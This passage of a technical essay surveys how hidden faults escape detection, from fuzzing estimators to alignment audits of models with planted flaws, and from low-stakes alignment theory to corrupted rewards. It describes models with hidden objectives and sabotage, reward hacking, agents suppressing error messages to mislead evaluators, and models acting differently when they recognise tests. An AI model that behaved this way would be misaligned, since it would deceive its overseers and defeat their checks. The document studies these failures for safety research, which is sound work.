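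The words "of the same kind" limit the estimate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as the risk from an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. A fuzzer that recognises bugs only by crashes can also run a path many times without revealing that the path corrupts a file when it doesn't crash.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared the estimates with what happened when they kept fuzzing eight real programs. The Good–Turing estimate was usually much too high, because it counts every piece of code that only one input has reached, and a single unusual input can reach a thousand such pieces. In their illustration, the hundredth input raises the estimated "probability" from 0.04 to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached code no other input reached, which gives 0.03. On the eight programs,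 this reduced the median error to about a fifth. In a separate test on four programs with known bugs, both methods gave valid but loose upper bounds on the chance of finding a new bug. Good–Turing overstated it by a factor of about 100 to 3,600, and their method by a factor of about 40 to 350.

When the search adapts, estimates can instead be too low. Most modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias. Lee and Böhme tested one estimator designed for this case and found it at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report that estimates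 of the total amount of reachable code also tend to be too low. They plan to test these estimators on generated programs where the right answer is known.

People who test AI systems adapt in much the same way. They follow up a promising attack with variations on it, so their findings are not independent samples of ordinary use.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

AI researchers have planted flaws in language models to measure how well they can find problems. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a game that the AI company Anthropic described in March 2025, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four human teams found this objective.

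Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents. A single agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When another agent combined the findings of many that ran in parallel, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so these rates may overstate its ability. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours tested, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

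Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They used two training methods to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then two others to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so the scores don't penalise false alarms.

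The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read internal activity helped less, and one tool meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

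The averages combine very different success rates. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Using conversation alone, it found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. A hit rate from these audits is therefore specific to the behaviour, training method and tool.

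The most realistic auditing game to date tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports flagged only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the incriminating transcripts for the other two.

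Three out of three is encouraging, but it rules out only hit rates below 37 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if it only does slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these hit rates are for flaws that researchers planted by training a finished model further on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small part of the model, and that the planted flaws may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually.

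Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether a planted flaw can be detected. They used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it from the models' internal activity. Success varied widely with the training method. The quirk was often harder to find when it came from the model's regular training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, and generally harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Hit rates for flaws planted in the usual way may therefore overstate how often natural flaws would be found.

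But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting often damages the model in other ways, for example by making its conversation repetitive. They examined 19 models from the collection of Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool revealed the planted flaw more clearly in models that had kept more of their general abilities, and the correlation with scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.76. A flaw in an undamaged model might therefore be easier to detect, at least with this tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to resist questioning about the planted flaws, which no one has done for most natural flaws.

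Since these effects work in opposite directions, nobody can correct the hit rate on planted flaws by a standard factor. Some new tools are also designed around planted flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a technique that trains a model to report behaviours it picked up in later training. Success on planted flaws would not show that the technique works on flaws that were there from the start.

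### Lower limits without upper limits

The estimates above would be the same however many faults were undetectable by any reviewer, user or tool, so a failure record alone can't put an upper limit on the number of hidden faults. It can give a lower limit, which is sometimes enough for a decision. If Ana and Ben's lists point to at least 50 faults and the company tolerates 40, it shouldn't release the product. If it tolerates 60, the estimate doesn't justify a release unless the company has some other reason to think that few faults are invisible to both reviewers.

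A detector that works differently can raise the lower limit. For example, comparing old files with their backups may reveal flaws that reviewers missed when they read a program's code. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the independent evaluator METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, and suspected that more remained undetected. It also worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested. If a model misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, tests that it recognises won't reveal the misbehaviour, even if many different people run them.

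## The argument that retraining on observed failures is enough

A team that can't tell how many faults remain might still keep the total harm small by retraining the system faster than the faults do damage. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out the conditions under which this would succeed. He wanted to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good training objective, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems meet these conditions.

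### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

- No small set of decisions matters much. People care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.
- People can assess the value of each decision, so training rewards the right ones.
- Developers retrain the system faster than harm accumulates.
- Training behaves like an online algorithm with a regret bound.

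The first premise requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources from people. If they try, their developers must have time to retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

Under these premises, developers don't have to anticipate difficult cases. When a new kind of case appears, the system may handle it badly at first, but the developers train it on those cases and it adapts. Each bad decision does little harm, so the system also does little harm over the whole period in which it adapts.

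### The ρk√T target

Christiano measures a decision by the expected utility if the system takes it and then behaves as an aligned model would in every later round. The largest difference any single decision can make to this utility is ρ. The latency, k, is the delay before the system can use new data, so the model that decides in round t + k has learned from everything up to round t. He aims for a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor".

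The table sets that constant to 1 and measures utility in dollars.

| ρ | k | Decisions (T) | Total gap | Gap per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 million | $1,000 | 0.1 cents |
| $1 | 100 | 1 million | $100,000 | 10 cents |
| $1 | 100 | 100 million | $1 million | 1 cent |
| $1 million | 1 | 1 million | $1 billion | $1,000 |

No decision loses more than ρ, so the gap can't exceed ρT anyway. The target is therefore informative only if k is well below √T.

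The derivation replaces aligned decisions with the system's real ones, one at a time, starting with the first. Suppose a fully aligned run is worth 100. The first real decision lowers this to 98, the second changes nothing, and the third lowers it to 97. The total shortfall is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, where each term is calculated as if all later decisions were aligned. Regret is then a sum of T terms, none larger than ρ, which is the usual form of an online-learning problem. For k = 1, a learner with a √T bound has regret of order ρ√T.

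For longer delays, we can run k copies of such a learner in rotation. Each copy handles every k-th decision, so its feedback always arrives in time, and its regret is of order ρ√(T/k). The k copies together have regret of order ρ√(kT), which is lower than the target. With k = 100 and a million decisions, that is 10,000ρ, compared with a target of 100,000ρ.

### Neural networks and slow consequences

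The fourth premise has been proved only for some learners. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce its loss. This method has a √T regret bound if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and Christiano acknowledges that a proof is out of reach for neural networks.

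He still expects a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find. He argues that if training gets stuck, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and that a satisfactory alignment method must in any case come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find. The argument is heuristic, and if the best model that training can find isn't aligned, the system can have low regret relative to that model and still behave badly.

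The second premise is also an idealization. Which decision is best may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so he settles for a system that does as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. He adds that a low-stakes world could still be dangerous. Even if safeguards slowed every large change to infrastructure or government into thousands of small steps, an AI system could gradually ruin things if people couldn't understand the individual steps. In that case the second premise would fail even though the first held.

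### When each mistake is cheap

The argument still holds when errors are missed at random, as long as the first premise holds. The expected number of mistakes is at most M/p, so if each mistake does harm of at most H, the expected total harm is at most HM/p. In an earlier post, *Handling Adversarial Errors* (2016), Christiano does the same calculation for a system whose overseers review a random 1 per cent of its decisions. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

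The post also shows how a check can look reasonable but rarely detect an error. Suppose a learner is asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The checker asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the three answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until a single number is left, which a person can check. If the learner's only false belief is that 1 is prime, its answers are all consistent, but the first one is always wrong. The checker finds the error only when the random choices lead to 1, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts, so the learner gives about 8,000 wrong answers on average before the error is found. Christiano concludes that overseers need a way to direct feedback to the cases most likely to surprise the learner.

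Even so, the harm can be tolerable. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, and each wrong answer costs a customer a $10 trip. If the chatbot needs at most 20 corrections and customers report one error in a hundred, it gives at most 2,000 wrong answers on average. These cost customers at most $20,000 in total, or 0.2 cents per conversation if there are ten million conversations.

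Slow retraining can add more harm than missed reports. If the corrected version goes live k = 1,000 conversations after the report, the old version can make up to 999 more mistakes. The bound becomes M(1/p + k − 1), or 21,980 wrong answers, which would cost about $220,000 in total but still only about 2 cents per conversation.

### When one mistake is irreparable

Suppose a learner with the same M and p controls a chemical plant, and any mistake destroys the plant. The bound allows 2,000 mistakes on average, but the first one ends the run. Better reporting wouldn't help, because even if M = 1 and p = 1, the learner gets its only correction after the plant is destroyed.

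Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning typically can't rule out such events without strong statistical assumptions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the researcher doubts that low stakes are realistic for very capable systems, because a really intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions if it tried to. Thorough evaluation is also probably too expensive to run on every decision. He concludes that developers need to train a system that is right every time, or very nearly.

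Vanishing average regret is too weak a goal here. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in each of its first 10,000 decisions and no chance afterwards. Over ten million decisions, the average risk is only one in a million per decision, and it keeps falling as the run gets longer. But the chance of getting through the first 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is about one in 22,000.

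Trial and error can fail even when the learner sees everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to a high reward forever and which to a low reward forever. If the rewards are 1 and 0 from the second round on, a wrong first choice loses T − 1 in reward, so guessing has an expected regret of (T − 1)/2. The learner finds out immediately whether it chose correctly, but it can't go back. In Christiano's terms, ρ is T − 1, so his target is larger than the total reward at stake.

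Some theories avoid the problem by redefining regret to compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current position. A learner in Hell then incurs no further regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

### Asking a mentor

A learner can avoid trying dangerous actions if someone else already knows which ones are safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input in each round, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

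The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs from all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers.

Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the chances are 99 and 98 per cent, regret is about 0.01. The aim is for total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the horizon grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help.

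The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. If the mentor considers it safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. The formal assumption, called local generalization, is that if the agent uses the mentor's answer for one input on a different input, the payoff drops by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Retraining on observed failures isn't enough in general. In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections. Each section has one safe action out of two, and knowing which one it is gives no information about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 100 questions, with L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action has an average risk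 of catastrophe of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about four in a million, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. More generally, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approaches zero, its chance of avoiding catastrophe also approaches zero in the worst case.

The main theorem therefore limits how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. The mentor's policy, meaning the rule that assigns an action to each input, must belong to a class that the agent knows. One of two further conditions must also hold:

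- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The inputs can then be arbitrary.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a similar but less demanding measure, and the inputs are "smooth". An adversary may choose the probabilities of the inputs but can't concentrate them too heavily on a few cases.

For example, the class of cut-offs on a continuous scale has infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of 1, so it qualifies only if the inputs are smooth.

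If n numbers within a fixed range describe each input, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both regret and the rate of questions therefore approach zero as T grows.

The algorithm runs exponential weights over the possible policies and updates the weights only after occasional random questions to the mentor. It also asks whenever the input is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The random questions limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit the harm of each disagreement. With n = 1, a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 100 times and each disagreement adds a risk of at most one in 10,000, so the total risk is at most about 0.01. With a billion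 rounds, there are about 1,000 disagreements, but each adds at most one in a million, so the total falls to about 0.001.

The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs get more complicated. The table uses a million rounds and the same simplifications.

| Numbers describing an input | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers, the agent would need about 10⁸⁴ rounds before the share of questions fell to 1 per cent.

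### Actions with lasting consequences

This theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't count the harm when an action leads the agent into worse situations than the mentor would have met. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* removes this limitation. Its agent moves between states without being reset, and some moves are irreversible. Regret is the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point minus the agent's reward, so it includes the reward the agent loses by getting trapped in a bad state that the mentor would have avoided.

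The proof has three steps. The first converts a learner that sees every correct answer into one that asks with probability p in each round, which multiplies its regret bound by 1/p, as in the M/p result. The second adds questions about unfamiliar states, so the remaining mistakes carry little risk. The third shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor also collects nearly as much reward. A deviation can spoil all later rounds, but this multiplies the regret for catastrophes by at most T + 1.

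The regret for catastrophes is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the lost reward is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), as is the number of questions. Over a million rounds, both are about 3 per cent of T when n = 1 and about 53 per cent when n = 10. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how far a state is from earlier ones, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem.

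### What the mentor has to know

The mentor supplies the information that the agent would otherwise get by trial and error, so the guarantees depend on what the mentor knows. The mentor must be available in any unfamiliar situation, answer before the agent acts, and follow a fixed policy. The theorems don't require that policy to be optimal, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

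Suppose the mentor's actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round. An agent that copies them perfectly has zero regret, but over a million rounds its chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if there is no such mentor. Asking the mentor more questions won't help if the mentor can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

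### Visible errors that come too late

Without a mentor, a learner can still be cautious if it has a safe alternative. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes* assumes that one option carries no risk, and that the learner starts with rough overestimates of how often it should check the others for catastrophes. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give the learner a policy that works well on familiar inputs but may fail badly on others. In each round, the learner either abstains, which earns 0 and reveals nothing, or commits to the policy, which earns at most 1 but has no limit on the loss. The reward for committing changes only gradually between similar inputs.

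Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops committing in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. Its regret is sublinear whenever the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution.

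Caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts a million rounds, and all its inputs are so far from the familiar ones that committing could either earn 1 every time or lose 999,999 every time. Apart from some noise, a single attempt would reveal which. But in the bad case, that attempt loses almost as much as the learner could gain over the whole run in the good case. If the learner never tries, it forgoes a million in the good case. Even if it decides at random whether to try, its worst-case regret is about 500,000.

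In the release game where no signal reveals hidden flaws, each flawed update adds a loss of only 1, but regret is still linear because the company never gets the information it needs. Retraining on observed failures therefore works only if failures are both recoverable and observable, and these are separate conditions. Raising the detection probability would help the company but not the operator of the chemical plant, who already sees every explosion.

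## Evaluators who cannot see the difference

So far the feedback has been true, missing or unable to reveal some errors, but it can also be false. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A person or a program sets the reward, and either can give the maximum to a bad result. The agent then receives feedback in every round, but some of it is systematically wrong.

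### A corrupted reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem formally. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward.

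In the model, the agent moves between states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward, R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). In most states C changes nothing, but in the shower the observed reward is 1 whatever the true reward is. Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best policy for the actual environment would.

Ordinary noise averages out if the agent visits a state often enough. The shower sensor gives the same false reading every time, so more visits don't help.

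If the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose that over the whole run the best policy in the original environment collects M, the worst collects m, and the agent collects g. The agent's regret is M − g in the original and g − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible in either environment, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

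For example, suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 when it showers and 0 when it bakes cakes. Either the sensor is accurate, or showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. If the robot spends x of T rounds in the shower, its regret is T − x in the first case and x in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least T/2. This is the same argument as for the release game, except that the signal is misleading rather than absent.

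Everitt and colleagues concede that this isn't surprising, because unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Their next result is more discouraging. Suppose the agent knows that at most two of ten states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and it can go to any state and stay there. Its average regret can still reach 0.9 per round, out of a possible 1. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, under almost any prior beliefs. After visiting every state, such an agent settles in whichever looks best. In the worst case, that state has the lowest true reward, and the best state looks like the worst. The agent never finds out, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is there.

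A "quantilising" agent can reduce regret by picking at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of heading for the state with the highest observed reward. If a share f of the states is corrupt and high rewards are common, the best threshold keeps average regret to at most 1 − (1 − √f)². With one corrupt state in a thousand, that is about 0.06, far below 0.9. The bound on total regret still grows in proportion to T, because the agent never learns which states are corrupt.

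### Checking a reward from elsewhere

The agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If the readings in both states give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, they must be correct, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. If each state gives a reading only of its own reward, the same values leave three possibilities: both true rewards are 0, both are 1, or the readings are correct.

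Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time, so that its average regret approaches zero, if each state meets one of two conditions. Either the agent can observe the state's reward from somewhere known to be safe, or it can observe it from more than 2q places, at most q of which are corrupt. With q = 2, it needs five reports, because at most two are false and the majority is then right. Careful laboratory evaluations might count as safe, and stories about human life could provide reports on almost any situation from many places. Watching a supervisor at work is less useful, because the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

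This majority vote assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets a report, not on what the report is about. That is plausible for a faulty sensor. But if five reviewers all lack the knowledge to spot a certain security flaw, they will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks them. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

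### A hidden error message

The reward used to train chatbots usually comes from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the system's attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to score well with that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people comparing attempts see only part of what the system did.

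In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. A successful CUDA installation still appears in the log, but a failed one leaves the log looking as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

The drivers are worth 1, CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further r, which is 1 here. Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. When the log shows the failure, the evaluator correctly values it at −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers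 the true value from −4 to −5 but raises the apparent value from −4 to −2.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these judgements favours suppressing errors, even though normal logging is better. To prevent this, the evaluator's suspicion would have to be above 5/(5 + r), or about 83 per cent, because only then does a hidden failure look worse than a visible one. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated choices, the agents' behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

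### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a truly optimal policy if it looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates it more on average. Here the average overestimate is 1.5 with suppressed errors and zero with normal logging.

A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but the evaluator estimates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging has a true value of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the evaluator can see whether it failed. This is overjustification,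 in which the policy has a lower true value than the optimal one but the evaluator underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that at least one of these two problems occurs whenever training on partial observations picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, provided that each state always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that training picks, because that policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher than the optimal policy's, or its average underestimate lower.

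### What the evaluator's choices leave open

Part of the trouble is that standard training treats evaluators as if they saw everything. A learner that knew what they saw and believed could interpret their choices more accurately. Lang and colleagues put these beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each log and a column for each history that could have produced it. This is the part for histories in which the agent installs the drivers first, if the evaluator always considers both explanations of an unclear log equally likely:

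| Log after the drivers | Stopped | Failed, hidden | Failed, shown | Succeeded, normal logging | Succeeded, errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA installed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The return function G gives the true value of each history, here 1, −5, −4, 11 and 11. Multiplying B by G gives the apparent value of each log, here −2, −4 and 11.

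The evaluator is assumed to choose between two logs at random, picking the one with the higher apparent value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference between the two apparent values and β measures how consistent the evaluator is. With β = 1 and d = 2, that probability is 88 per cent. A learner that knows β can calculate d from the probability, so with enough comparisons it can find all the apparent values up to an additive constant. It can't learn anything else from the choices, because they depend on G only through BG.

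The main theorem describes what remains unknown. Another return function G̃ would lead to exactly the same choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to a set that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. The first part, ker B, contains all the changes to the values of histories that leave the apparent value of every log as it was. The second part, im Γ, contains the values that can arise by adding up a reward for each state the agent passes through. The constant is harmless, because it raises the value of every policy equally.

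The ambiguity can cause harm in the CUDA example. Both kinds of success are worth 11, and they produce the same log. If success with suppressed errors were worth 21 and success with normal logging were worth 1, the evaluator would still value the log at 11 and make the same choices. A learner that settled on these values would value suppressing errors at 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and normal logging at −1.5. It would therefore suppress errors, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

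Lang and colleagues tried this kind of learner in four simulated settings where standard training failed. It found the optimal policy in three of them, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there too. In the fourth, the learner kept suppressing errors.

### When the ambiguity vanishes

There is no ambiguity if the evaluator sees the whole history and the learner knows this. Random noise is also harmless if it can be undone. Suppose each outcome has a 10 per cent chance of being logged wrongly, success as failure or failure as success, and the evaluator knows this and reasons correctly about it. The apparent values are then known mixtures of the true ones, so the learner can solve for the true ones. If the chance were 50 per cent, successes and failures would look the same in the log on average, and the learner could not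 recover the true values.

When several histories always produce the same log, B alone can't determine their separate values, but the way rewards add up may still do so. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. Installing Python adds, say, 1 to the reward, installing NumPy adds another 5, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails, so a successful installation produces the same log as stopping after Python.

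The learner can separate them by using other histories:

- Doing nothing is worth 0, and a failed NumPy installation without Python is worth −1, so a failure costs 1.
- Python followed by a failed NumPy installation is worth 0, so Python alone is worth 1.
- Suppose the evaluator thinks a silent log means NumPy with probability 10 per cent, and values that log at 1.5. Since 1.5 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, the silent success is worth 6.

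Standard training fails here even though the choices contain all the information. If installations succeed half the time, the best policy is to install NumPy with normal logging. A trusting evaluator, who is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, would reward an agent for stopping after Python. The sceptical evaluator in the list above would lead the agent to switch on a long, detailed log that nobody wants, to prove it had installed NumPy.

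The learner never knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred values. But the constant of proportionality can be large. If the evaluator in the NumPy example gives silent success a probability of 1 per cent, they value the silent log at 1.05. A learner that assumes 2 per cent would infer that silent success is worth 3.5 instead of 6.

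People also don't think in terms of complete histories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as "the job is done" or "files are damaged". Suppose an evaluator rates a finished job 1 and a finished job with visible damage −4. The learner infers that damage is worth −5. It can then value a finished job with hidden damage at −4, even though the evaluator saw nothing wrong and rated it 1.

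The ambiguity always vanishes if the true features of every history are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator perceives in various observations. In the example, the evaluator only needs to see damage sometimes. If the evaluator never saw it, the learner couldn't tell from the feedback how bad damage is. The method also requires the learner to recognise the hidden damage and to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could supply approximate versions of both, but they haven't tested this.

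### How close the match with partial monitoring is

The tests for zero ambiguity and for global observability use the same linear algebra. In both, the feedback determines certain weighted sums of unknown numbers, and the learner can calculate only combinations of those sums. The CUDA evaluator makes the same choices when value shifts from one kind of success to the other, just as the signals in the release game stay the same when updates with hidden flaws replace safe ones.

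The match is exact for the linear version of partial monitoring, where the unknown vector lists the reward of each state. If the learner knows how often each policy visits each state, the value of a policy is a weighted sum of these rewards, and so is each difference that the evaluator's choices reveal. The game is globally observable if the difference in value between any two policies is a combination of the revealed differences. Zero ambiguity guarantees this but isn't necessary, because the ambiguity might involve only events that happen equally often under every policy, and so not affect the choice between them.

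Lang and colleagues' setting only resembles the finite games. In those games the learner knows the losses and has to find out how often each outcome occurs, whereas Lang and colleagues' learner can see what happened and has to find out how much people value it. A belief matrix also differs from a signal matrix because it describes what a person thinks, which may be false, rather than how signals arise. The ambiguity theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible log, including logs of harmful actions, so it does not establish how much harm the learner does while collecting them or how fast regret grows.

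### How selection concentrates hidden errors

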